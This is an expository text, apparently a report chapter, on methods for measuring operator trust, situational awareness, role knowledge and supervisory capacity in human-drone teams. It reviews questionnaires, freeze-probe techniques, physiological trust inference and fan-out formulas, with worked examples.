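Researchers often define trust in automation as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) distinguish this attitude from two things that precede it, a person's fairly stable propensity to trust and their view of how trustworthy a particular system is. They also distinguish it from reliance on the system, which may follow. Questionnaires can capture the propensity, the view and the attitude, but only behaviour shows reliance. Kohn and colleagues complain that novice researchers often invent unvalidated measures and treat trust as a single thing, and so may measure a different part of the process from the one they meant to study.

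The most familiar trust questionnaire is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Its statements include "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but a later analysis found two correlated factors. If so, a single total might not show that an operator both trusts and distrusts the system. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on a range of AI applications in two studies and found it valid and reliable. They also validated a short form, because 12 items are often too many for frequent use.

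The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) with defence testing in mind. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that until recently researchers had learned about trust only by observing how far people relied on a system. TOAST has nine items, four on whether users understand the system and five on how well they think it performs. This division is useful to testers because a drone operator who rates performance high and understanding low may be trusting the thermal cameras without knowing that hot rubble makes them unreliable.

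*Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger collection, assembled by the US Army's research laboratory. The software includes about 40 self-report options, and testers choose which to give each participant at each stage of an experiment. The trust scales fall into two groups, and the table lists some from each.

| Scale in the toolkit | Items | Group |
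|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | 6 | General propensity |
| Complacency-potential rating scale | 20 | General propensity |
| Checklist of trust between people and automation (the Trust in Automation Scale) | 12 | Trust in the system at hand |
| System trustworthiness scale, for robots | 5 | Trust in the system at hand |
| Human-robot interaction trust scale | 32 | Trust in the system at hand |
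| Trust perception scale for human-robot interaction | 40 | Trust in the system at hand |

Testers would measure the operator's general propensity to trust machines once, before the operator first works with the drones, and trust in the specific drones after each mission. This would let them distinguish an operator who distrusts machines in general from one who has learned to distrust drone 3.

The toolkit displays high trust in green and low trust in red, which could mislead a commander, because high trust in an unreliable drone is dangerous. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that the colours may have to change once the software recommends when to intervene. Any trust questionnaire likewise measures only how much the operator trusts the drones, so testers also need data on the drones' actual performance to judge whether that trust is calibrated.

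*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that existing surveys, written for trust between people or trust in automation, may miss what is specific to human-autonomy teams. An operator who trusts three drones and distrusts the fourth has no obvious way to rate a statement about "the system". Asking about each drone separately would solve this but make the form four times as long.

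### Perceived situational awareness

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a popular self-rating that operators complete after a mission. They rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demand it placed on their attention (D) and the supply of attention they had available (S). The score is understanding minus the excess of demand over supply:

SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose the drone operator gives a single rating from 1 to 7 for each part. With an understanding of 6, a demand of 4 and a supply of 5, the score is 6 − (4 − 5) = 7. In a busier mission, demand rises to 7 and the score drops to 4, even though the operator understands the situation equally well.

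This illustrates a frequent criticism of SART, that it largely measures mental workload (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). The same paper cites research combining many studies, in which SART predicted mission performance only weakly and did not predict how well operators answered factual questions about the situation. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale, a self-rating for infantry, avoids the workload problem by covering perception, comprehension and projection, but its scores did not predict mission performance.

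People cannot easily rate their knowledge of things they have not noticed, which may explain some of these results. The operator who overlooks the hovering drone could sincerely rate their understanding as 6. For this reason, Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses treat self-ratings as measures of perceived awareness. They accept that vetted self-ratings may be enough if a system merely might affect awareness, but they want objective measures and a comparison with the older system if its purpose is to improve awareness.

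Perceived awareness is still worth measuring because an operator who wrongly feels well informed has little reason to recheck the situation. A large gap between a high self-rating and poor answers to factual questions is therefore itself a warning sign.

An expert can also rate the operator during the mission, which avoids relying on the operator's memory. Green and colleagues report some evidence that ratings on one such scale, developed for platoon leaders in urban operations, agree with answers to factual questions and predict performance. However, the expert can see only behaviour, and testers would have to develop new items to use the scale for drone operators.

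### Inferring trust from signals

Trust can change within a minute of a drone's mistake, and a questionnaire given at the end of the mission will miss the change. Asking more often interrupts the work. Two experiments in 2025 explored whether sensors could measure trust instead.

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could review its classifications and agree or disagree. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in some sessions and 84 per cent in others, and its explanations were in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants rated their trust on a slider. Each person completed four sessions of six trials, with eight ratings per trial, so the study collected 2,304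 ratings in total.

Six kinds of sensor recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical brain activity and blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers added button clicks and background questionnaires, for a total of 680 possible predictors, and used a statistical procedure to select the useful ones for a linear model. They repeated the selection and fitting ten times, each time holding back one trial from every session for testing. On average, the models used 320 predictors and achieved a Q² of 0.64, meaning they accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in ratings from the held-back trials. The typical error was about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

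This is a good result for tracking people whose data the models were trained on. It is much weaker evidence for monitoring a new operator, because every test trial came from a person and a session that had also supplied training data. Predictions got worse when Rindfuss and colleagues held back all of one person's data. Predictions were also worse for participants whose trust swung sharply, who are probably the ones a supervisor would most want to monitor. The possible predictors included a slider on which participants reported, after each trial, how much they had relied on the system, so the method was not entirely free of questionnaires.

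Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, inferred trust from electrical brain activity alone. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90 and 30 per cent without warning. The students moved a trust slider whenever they wished, between 66 and 281 times each, while a 62-electrode cap recorded their brain activity.

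The researchers built a separate model for each person and compared two kinds of predictor: the strength of the signal over each region of the brain, which is the traditional choice, and the synchrony between signals from different regions. Synchrony in the network of frontal and central electrodes gave smaller errors than signal strength for all ten participants, and each of the other six networks did so for seven to nine. The reduction in error ranged from a few per cent for some participants to more than half for one.

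Bales and colleagues did not try to find a single pattern for everyone. Their models performed worst for the participants who changed their ratings most rapidly. Each model had 30 predictors, which is a lot for a participant who moved the slider only 66 times. The test data came from the same hour-long experiment as the training data. The researchers also discarded slower brain rhythms, which other research links to trust, because blinking contaminated them.

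In both experiments, accuracy means agreement with the slider, so if participants misjudge their own trust, the model will learn the misjudgement. These methods can make self-report more continuous, but they cannot correct its errors. They are also impractical for a rescue crew at present. Rindfuss and colleagues concede that wearing all six sensors at work is unrealistic, and suggest that one or two might eventually be enough. Until then, a drone tester would learn more from a short questionnaire at a natural pause.

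### Combining behaviour, surveys and interviews

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook says opinion questionnaires are insufficient on their own, but behaviour alone is no easier to interpret. Rindfuss and colleagues note that workload, fatigue and situational awareness influence the actions researchers use as signs of trust. An operator may accept a drone's detections because they trust it, or because they have no time to check. A survey helps separate these explanations, and an interview can reveal a reason the survey doesn't cover.

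Suppose the medics complain about a wasted trip, so the coordinator tells everyone to check twice. Late in the shift, the drone operator starts sending drones back for a second look at almost every marked spot. From the activity log alone, an evaluator could infer that the operator had lost trust in the drones. But the operator's TOAST score is as high as before, the operator reports little time pressure on the NASA-TLX, and the interview reveals the coordinator's instruction. Retraining the operator to trust the drones would not help, because the operator was following an instruction that the test plan did not mention.

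*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work for a Pentagon centre on measuring calibrated trust. The researchers collected both qualitative and quantitative measures from more than 80 Army soldiers in table-top exercises, force-on-force exercises, simulations and engineering events. Trying the measures in different settings is valuable because a questionnaire that works in a table-top exercise may be too long for a tired crew.

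Green and colleagues advise testers to give few surveys after long missions, to limit fatigue and distorted memories. For the drone team, a workable session might consist of NASA-TLX, TOAST and a few role statements straight after landing, followed by an interview about moments the testers marked in the log. The interview should come last because spending ten minutes discussing the hovering drone will change how an operator rates their awareness and trust.

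## Probe questions for situational awareness and role knowledge

An operator who overlooks a hovering drone can still sincerely claim to be well informed, so testers also need probe questions, which have right and wrong answers. Of the two most studied ways to ask them, one stops the mission and hides the screens while the operator answers. The other keeps the mission and screens running and measures how long the operator takes to answer.

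### Freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. It starts with a goal-directed task analysis, which identifies what the operator needs to know. As Green and colleagues describe it, analysts interview people who know the system and the work, arrange the operator's goals and decisions in a hierarchy, and list the information each decision requires at the three levels of awareness. The drone operator's main goal is to find every casualty, and one subgoal is to keep every sector covered, which involves deciding when one drone should relieve another.

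The analysts turn each piece of information that this decision requires into a question that testers can score:

| Level | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which drone has the least battery? | Battery levels in the simulator at the freeze |
| Comprehension | Which drone cannot finish its sector on its present battery? | Ground left to search and rate of power use |
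| Projection | Which sector will be the first to have no drone searching it? | A copy of the simulation, run forward without new commands |

The copy is necessary because the operator may prevent the gap by sending a relief drone after the freeze. Testers should also decide before the trials how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct, for example within ten percentage points for a battery level. A tolerance chosen afterwards could favour one design over another.

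In the test mission, the simulation stops without warning and the screens go blank. The operator answers the questions from memory, the screens come back, and the mission resumes from the same moment. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, bring together the published advice on how to do this:

- Give the operator three to five training trials first.
- Freeze each scenario at least two or three times, at random moments three to six minutes apart, and never in the first three minutes.
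- Ask 10 to 15 questions per freeze, and finish within two minutes.

Freezes should come at random times because operators who can predict one will memorise the screen just before it. Researchers often simplify the procedure, however. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) paused each trial four times and asked two of six questions aloud at each pause. The pauses came at different times in each of the three trials, so participants could not learn the schedule, but each trial produced only eight answers, fewer than the published advice recommends for a single freeze.

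Moens and colleagues also advise against combining scores across levels of situational awareness. Suppose that operators with one screen design answer 90 per cent of perception questions correctly, 70 per cent of comprehension questions and 40 per cent of projection questions, while operators with another design score 65, 68 and 67 per cent. Both designs average 67 per cent, but the first probably needs a forecast of coverage gaps, and the second needs to show basic facts more clearly. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which full automation lowered operators' comprehension, compared with partial automation or none. Averaging comprehension with the other scores could have made that effect look smaller.

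### Asking without a freeze

Francis Durso and colleagues introduced the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in a 1995 pilot study of chess expertise. The study appeared in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, a conference volume edited by Garland and Endsley (1995).

Testers again derive the questions from a task analysis. In *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers*, for example, researchers broke the handling of a departing aircraft into steps, labelled each step with a level of awareness, and wrote matching questions. During the mission, a signal alerts the operator to a waiting question. The operator accepts it when the work allows, reads it with every screen still visible, and answers. Software records how long the answer took.

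A quick correct answer indicates good awareness, because the operator either knew the fact or knew where to look. If, for example, a drone operator takes two seconds to name the drone with the least battery but eleven to say which sector will lose coverage, they probably worked out the second answer on the spot. Testers have to count wrong answers separately, or an operator who guesses quickly will look well informed.

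Letting busy operators postpone questions is considerate, but it biases the sample. Operators will tend to answer in quiet moments, so testers learn least about periods of overload. Testers can at least record how long operators postponed each question, which shows when they had no attention to spare.

Testers can also disguise a probe as part of the work. *Integrating Situation Awareness Assessment Into Test and Evaluation* (Bolstad and Cuevas, 2010) describes open-ended questions that testers embed in a task's spoken communication. For the drone team, a tester playing a medic could ask over the radio which sector drone 4 is searching. This hardly disturbs the mission, but the tester can't ask many such questions and still be convincing as a medic.

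### How good the two techniques are

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones. It appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021. As the inventor of SAGAT, she was not a neutral judge, and her results favoured it:

| Result of the meta-analysis | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the technique detected a predicted difference in awareness | 85.5% | 64% |
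| Average correlation with performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

Endsley called the percentage in the first row "sensitivity". The SAGAT figure comes from 152 studies. According to Moens and colleagues, it was higher, at 94 per cent, in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes, an adequate sample, and separate analysis by level or question.

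Sensitivity in this sense assumes that the predicted differences were real. If a new display had no effect on awareness, a technique that correctly detected no difference would still count as insensitive. Part of the rise to 94 per cent may also come from larger samples and several separate analyses, which give a study more chances to detect a difference.

The correlations with performance have a more serious problem, which Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. She also scored each paper on how well awareness predicted performance, and gave the full score to any paper with at least one significant correlation, however many others were not significant.

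Bakdash and colleagues show how generous this rule is. The median paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 participants has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. The chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent. Most such papers would therefore earn the full score, even though each test has a 59 per cent chance of missing the relationship.

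When Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 reported correlations, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these values shows that the share of variation in performance accounted for by awareness scores fell from 21 to 8 per cent. The lower estimate is also flawed, because Bakdash and colleagues kept the comparison direct by retaining ten papers that had wrongly treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. However, a moderate relationship is also consistent with *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies. The small gap between SAGAT and SPAM in the second row of the table deserves little weight, because the same filter inflated both figures.

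Even a good measure would likely show only a moderate correlation, because the drone operator may know that drone 2 is about to run out of battery but have no spare drone to send.

A meta-review by Moens and colleagues, published in *Human Factors* in January 2026, covers 14 systematic reviews, at least 477 studies and 38 measures of situational awareness. They found little evidence of reliability or validity for most of the measures. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, and they recommend it as the best current practice. They acknowledge that this evidence came from Endsley's own reviews, although many different researchers carried out the more than 200 studies those reviews covered. Researchers often validate other measures by comparing them with SAGAT, which gives an advantage to any measure that shares its assumptions.

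The evidence of reliability is thinner. One study of nursing students reported a Cronbach's alpha between 0.37 and 0.72 for SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for real-time probes. A low alpha is less damaging here than it would be for a questionnaire, because an operator who knows drone 2's battery level need not also know where drone 4 is. A more useful check would be whether a second set of questions, written from the same task analysis, ranks operators and designs in the same order. Testers write new probes for each system, so SAGAT's good record in published studies does not guarantee that a particular set of drone questions will work well. For this reason, Moens and colleagues urge researchers to publish their questions.

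### Intrusion and memory

Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that freezing a simulation to question the operator can disturb the awareness that testers want to measure, and that the questions can act as cues. A drone operator asked about batteries at the first freeze will probably watch the batteries for the rest of the mission.

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley tested the freeze technique in two studies and found that it was not intrusive. None of the 11 studies in her later meta-analysis found that it harmed performance or workload. This is fairly good evidence that freezes do not worsen performance, but it does not show that awareness stays the same, since an operator could pay more attention to the batteries and perform just as well as before. Moens and colleagues regard that question as open. Testers can limit any effect on awareness by drawing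 from a large pool of questions, and can check for it by running some missions without freezes.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes SAGAT as impractical for brief trials, where a freeze would disrupt the task. A three-minute trial would end before the earliest freeze the published advice allows.

Another objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory, while real operators can look at their screens. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, so people with good memories do not seem to have an unfair advantage, but the test can still ask for facts that nobody needs to remember. The drone operator can read a battery level in a second, so SPAM is well suited to testing it. SAGAT is well suited to testing whether the operator knows that obstacle avoidance is on or off, because someone flying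 by hand towards a tower has no time to look it up. SPAM scores can mislead because they correlate with workload, and a busy operator may answer slowly despite being well informed.

### Probes in operational tests

Green and colleagues prefer probes to questionnaires as a measure of awareness, but they consider probes a poor fit for traditional operational testing, which should resemble real missions, because the mission has to pause for the questions. They propose adding smaller tests to the main one. Testers could run a realistic mission in a simulator or hold an excursion, a separate exercise of less than a day with some of the participants and a restricted set of missions. The restrictions let testers know the ground truth at every pause and write suitable questions beforehand.

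Freezes can also work outside a simulator if the testers control enough of the scene. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026), participants worked with a physical robot while wearing an augmented-reality headset. At three set points, the researchers paused the robot, told the participant to stand still and turned the headset display white. The participant then answered questions about the robot and the surroundings. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise that paused at two set times a day while staff members answered a questionnaire on their monitors. The exercise resumed once they had submitted their answers.

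Drones in flight are harder to pause. All four could hover while the operator answers, but three two-minute freezes would use six minutes of battery. The wind, the smoke and the people on the ground would also keep moving, so the situation after the freeze would differ from the one the operator described.

Green and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no interruption. Military commanders define "essential elements of information", the facts they most need from units in the field. If testers know the true answers, they can calculate what share of these facts a unit reported, how many reports were correct, and how long they took. Suppose the rescue coordinator asks for the condition of 20 buildings and the drone operator reports correctly on 15, for a score of 75 per cent. The method keeps the mission realistic, but Green and colleagues stress that it has not yet been validated. Its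 main weakness is that an operator may know the condition of a building but be too busy to report it, so a missing report is poor evidence that the operator didn't know.

### Disputes about the construct

Some researchers doubt that situational awareness can be measured at all. In the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings calls it an abstraction that cannot be quantified and should not be used to explain human error. Such explanations easily become circular, because an investigator can infer from an error that the operator lacked awareness and then use that lack of awareness to explain the same error.

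Billings nevertheless accepts that researchers can measure what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation, which is all that a probe requires. Testers can avoid much of the dispute by reporting which facts operators knew. For example, "Operators knew which drone had lost its link in 12 of 20 freezes" (an illustrative result) is informative under any theory of awareness, unlike "Awareness was 60 per cent".

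Billings also draws on Richard Pew's distinction between three kinds of awareness, which helps testers interpret wrong answers. Ideal awareness matches reality exactly, attainable awareness is the best a perfect observer could achieve with the available information, and actual awareness is what the operator has. If the screen shows that drone 3 has stopped searching and the operator misses it, the remedy is a clearer display or better training. If the link is down and the screen shows only the drone's last known position, no operator could say where the drone is now, and training would not help. Testers should therefore record, for every question, whether the answer was available to the operator at the time.

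Other critics locate awareness in the whole system of people, displays and machines. On this view, a team can be well informed even if the operator does not know drone 2's battery level, as long as the software tracks it and will raise an alert in time. Moens and colleagues cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that investigators can misuse the idea of awareness to accuse people of "losing" it. Probes can partly address the whole-system criticism if testers ask every team member the same questions and compare the answers. This would show where knowledge is at a given moment, but not how it got there.

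### Accuracy and agreement in a team

Bolstad and Cuevas distinguish team awareness from shared awareness. A team has good team awareness if each member knows what their own job requires. It has good shared awareness if members have the same understanding of the facts that several of them need. For example, the medics don't need to know drone 2's battery level, but they and the drone operator both need to know which casualties the operator has confirmed.

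Probes can reveal a gap in shared awareness even when an exercise seems successful. Bolstad and Cuevas describe a simulated brigade exercise that tried out a new way of organising the unit and was generally considered a success. SAGAT answers showed that the deputy commander, stationed away from the commander, had been unable to develop the same level of awareness.

If the drone operator and the rescue coordinator both wrongly believe that a sector is finished, they agree but will leave casualties behind. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, therefore count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. They studied 17 people training to coordinate military rescues from four separate workstations. They stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked seven questions. The first was how many incidents the participant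 knew of, and most of the others were about the details of each incident.

An ordinary percentage of correct answers would ignore incidents that a participant had forgotten or imagined. Saner and colleagues corrected for this. If there were three incidents and the participant reported four, the count was wrong by a third, so they multiplied the participant's average on the remaining questions by 0.67. With the correction, the mean individual score fell from 0.27 to 0.21. To measure sharing, they took the proportions p₁ and p₂ that two participants got right on a question and calculated:

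similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

They averaged the results over the questions and again corrected for miscounted incidents. The correction lowered mean shared awareness from 0.60 to 0.40, so the uncorrected scores would have overstated how well informed the teams were.

The formula compares how much two people know, but not whether they know the same things. Suppose one person can describe only the first two of four incidents, and the other only the last two. Both score 0.5, so their similarity is a perfect 1, although they know about none of the same incidents. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assesses how close people are in their general level of knowledge. They had little choice, because the staff who supplied the correct answers were also running the exercise and could not record each error in detail.

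With better records, testers can compare the two members' answers question by question. Both may be right, only one may be right, or both may be wrong, with either the same wrong answer or different ones.

### Scoring the machine's picture of the situation

Under the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, testers should assess awareness in autonomous team members as well as human ones. This requires access to the machine's stored data about the situation. At each freeze, testers copy values from the drones' software, such as each drone's estimated position, the ground it has marked as searched and its predicted battery life. They then convert these values into answers to the questions put to the operator and score them by the same rules as the operator's answers.

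Moens and colleagues remark that the non-human parts of a system are difficult to question. This is true of a commercial product that hides its internal data, or of a neural network whose internal values have no plain meaning. A drone with an explicit map is much easier to question. If the software stores no answer to a question, such as whether rubble blocks the medics' path, testers should record that it cannot answer, and the operator will have to supply that knowledge.

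The correct answers must come from a source independent of the drone. If drone 3's estimate of its position is off by 50 metres, its log and its map will contain the same error. A simulator has the true position, but testers in the field need separate tracking equipment.

In an illustrative test, testers ask 100 questions that both the operator and the drones' software should be able to answer. The operator answers 70 correctly, the software answers 80 correctly, and 60 of these are questions that both answer correctly. Only the operator is therefore right on 70 − 60 = 10 questions, only the software is right on 80 − 60 = 20, and both are wrong on the remaining 100 − 60 − 10 − 20 = 10.

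| | Drones right | Drones wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Operator wrong | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

On 20 per cent of the questions, the software has a fact that the operator lacks, so designers should look at how the screen presents it. On 10 per cent, the operator has information that the drones lack, such as that a crane has moved into a sector, and needs a quick way to send it to them. If the operator and the drones shared all their information, and the team always identified the correct answer when they differed, it could answer 90 per cent of the questions. The last 10 per cent would require better sensors or another source of information.

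When the operator and the software both give wrong answers, testers should also check whether the answers match. If the operator thinks a sector is finished because the software has wrongly marked it as finished, nothing on the screen will make the operator suspicious. If the answers differ, the operator at least has a chance to notice the conflict.

None of this could have been inferred from the separate scores of 70 and 80 per cent, because the share of questions that both members get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Whatever that share is, the similarity formula applied to these two totals gives 1 − 10/150 = 0.93.

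### Role probes

Probes can also test whether people know their roles. For example, "Who controls drone 3 now?" has a correct answer at every moment if the software logs each transfer of authority. Saner and colleagues included a similar question in their rescue exercise, asking who was coordinating the search and rescue for each incident. They averaged the answers into their awareness scores, but a tester interested in role clarity would report them separately.

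Role questions can cover the present state, its meaning and what will happen next:

| Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Who is flying drone 3 now? | The log of transfers |
| Who is responsible for keeping it clear of buildings? | The log and the role table |
| Who will fly it if the radio link drops? | The handover requirement |

The operator should be able to answer "nobody" or "I don't know". Otherwise, an operator who doesn't know would have to guess between themselves and the software, and would be right about half the time.

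The answer key may be wrong. If the log switches to "automatic" before the software resumes obstacle avoidance, an operator who correctly says that nobody is keeping the drone clear of buildings will be marked wrong. To catch such cases, a designer and an experienced operator can answer the questions independently before the test. Wherever they disagree, the role needs a clearer definition before anyone can score an operator's knowledge of it.

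Suppose that testers ask 50 times over several missions who controls a particular drone, and 40 of the operators' answers match the log. Ten of the questions come within ten seconds of a handover, and the operators answer only two of those correctly. They answer 38 of the other 40 correctly, or 95 per cent. The overall score of 80 per cent may look acceptable even though the operators usually don't know who has control just after a handover.

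Two correct answers out of ten is worse than guessing between two parties, which would produce about five. The operators may be confident but mistaken, believing that whoever had control before the handover still has it. Testers can check whether the wrong answers name the previous holder of control. If they do, the handover signal is probably too weak or too late.

Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. Testers would need more handovers, and preferably more operators, to judge whether a new signal had met a numerical requirement. Still, the difference between 20 and 95 per cent is far too large to put down to chance.

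Random freezes would probably have missed the problem. If a 40-minute mission has five handovers, the ten-second periods after them add up to 50 seconds, or about 2 per cent of the mission. Testers therefore have to time some freezes to follow handovers. They should keep others random, so that the operator cannot infer from a freeze that control has just changed.

This deliberate timing lowers the overall score, because a fifth of the questions came just after a handover, although such moments make up only 2 per cent of the mission. Weighting the two results by time gives 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 95, or 93.5 per cent. This is a better estimate of how often the operators know who has control, but it hides their poor score after handovers even more than the 80 per cent figure did, so testers should report that score separately.

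They can also ask role questions as SPAM does, leaving the screen visible and timing the response. This is useful when the screen does show who has control, because the operator still has to find out soon enough. If the operator takes six seconds to find out who is flying drone 3, and the drone is moving at ten metres per second, it will have travelled 60 metres by then.

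## Activity logs and the measurement of control

Testers need time-stamped records of what people and machines did to measure control, because an operator may know who is flying drone 3 and still act too late to save it. A simulator can log when a problem begins, when an alert appears, every click and command, every transfer of authority, and the drone's response. Testers can use the intervals between these entries to calculate how much attention the drones require, how long handovers take, and how often the operator steps in at the right moment.

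### Interaction time, neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to understand the machine's situation, decide what to do and give the command. Fan-out is the number of similar machines one person can run.

Suppose each search drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention (illustrative times). While one drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to 60 / 15 = 4 others. Counting the first drone, that makes five:

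fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive the same result from the share of attention that each machine requires. One drone takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, so five drones take all of it. They also warn against pursuing neglect time for its own sake. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises, but it also takes longer to finish the job.

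An operator could handle at most five drones, and doing so would leave no free time. Four drones would keep the operator busy for 60 of every 75 seconds, or 80 per cent of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the limit is three drones.

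The simple formula also assumes that the operator attends to each drone as soon as it needs help. In practice, a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits an average of five seconds before each interaction, fan-out drops to 60 / (15 + 5) + 1 = 4.

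Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people who each supervised four simulated aircraft on strike missions. They timed each interaction from when a person selected an aircraft with a problem until the person sent it a solution. They counted queueing time when several aircraft needed help and the person went straight from one to the next. If an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing else, the researchers attributed the wait to a loss of situational awareness. Delay from these unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 for queues. Including waiting time reduced predicted capacity in the busier missions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

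The rule for unnoticed problems is practical but crude, because someone thinking hard without touching the mouse looks the same in the log as someone who is unaware. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that they could not detect when people were reorienting to a new problem. They also had only three participants for each level of automation, so the percentages are rough. The finding that inattention caused more delay than queueing is more convincing, because the difference was large.

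### How well fan-out predicts capacity

Early attempts to measure neglect time in advance gave values that were too high. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, placed simulated robots at random points in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress unaided. Videos showed that users redirected robots that were heading for dead ends, and often set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to solve problems themselves, so neglect times in actual use were shorter.

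Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out then equals activity time divided by interaction time. If the robot keeps working during the interaction, activity time includes both interaction time and neglect time, so this formula agrees with the earlier one.

They also measured fan-out directly by giving each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. People kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the second figure rose to 9.1. Capacity thus depends on the operator, the software and the task, and a limit measured over open ground may be far too high for a drone team working among damaged towers.

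Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas harder by using them to predict capacity from sessions with a different number of robots. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes. Any robot still inside at the end was lost. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but losses had already risen between four and six. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth relative to an object.

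The basic formula's predictions rose with the number of robots people had used in the measured session, and reached the correct range only with data from six or eight robots. People with few robots had time to micromanage them, which shortened the measured neglect times. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions fairly consistent but too low. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings compared was reliably right. A tester who times an operator with two drones should therefore be cautious about using those times to approve a team of six.

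*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the error to the concept of neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person thinks it can. Their new model separates the two, and in their study it predicted fan-out better than the two most common models, both of which overestimated it. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the person's estimate differs from that ability.

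The older formulas illustrate why an error in either direction reduces capacity. If the operator returns to each drone after 30 seconds, although it could work for 60, fan-out is 30 / 15 + 1 = 3. If the operator returns only after 90 seconds, each drone waits 30 seconds for help, and fan-out is 60 / (15 + 30) + 1, or about 2.3. Better software would not help the first operator much until the operator learned to rely on it. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports that the new model also outperformed older ones across three experiments, including some in which people commanded robots in groups. Group commands allowed larger teams but made it harder to observe and direct individual robots.

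Designers still use the simpler formulas to choose team sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for drone fleets, based its calculation on times from three pilot studies. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds and manual control about 38, while a take-off after charging took five. Take-offs made up half of the interactions, so the average interaction lasted between 21 and 28 seconds, which implies a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12. But if two drones need new routes at once, one will wait for nearly a minute.

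*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with one robot that a person overseeing ten would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages do not establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times. For a rescue team, testers should report the longest waits as well as the mean, and include some missions in which several drones need help at the same time.

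### Handover time

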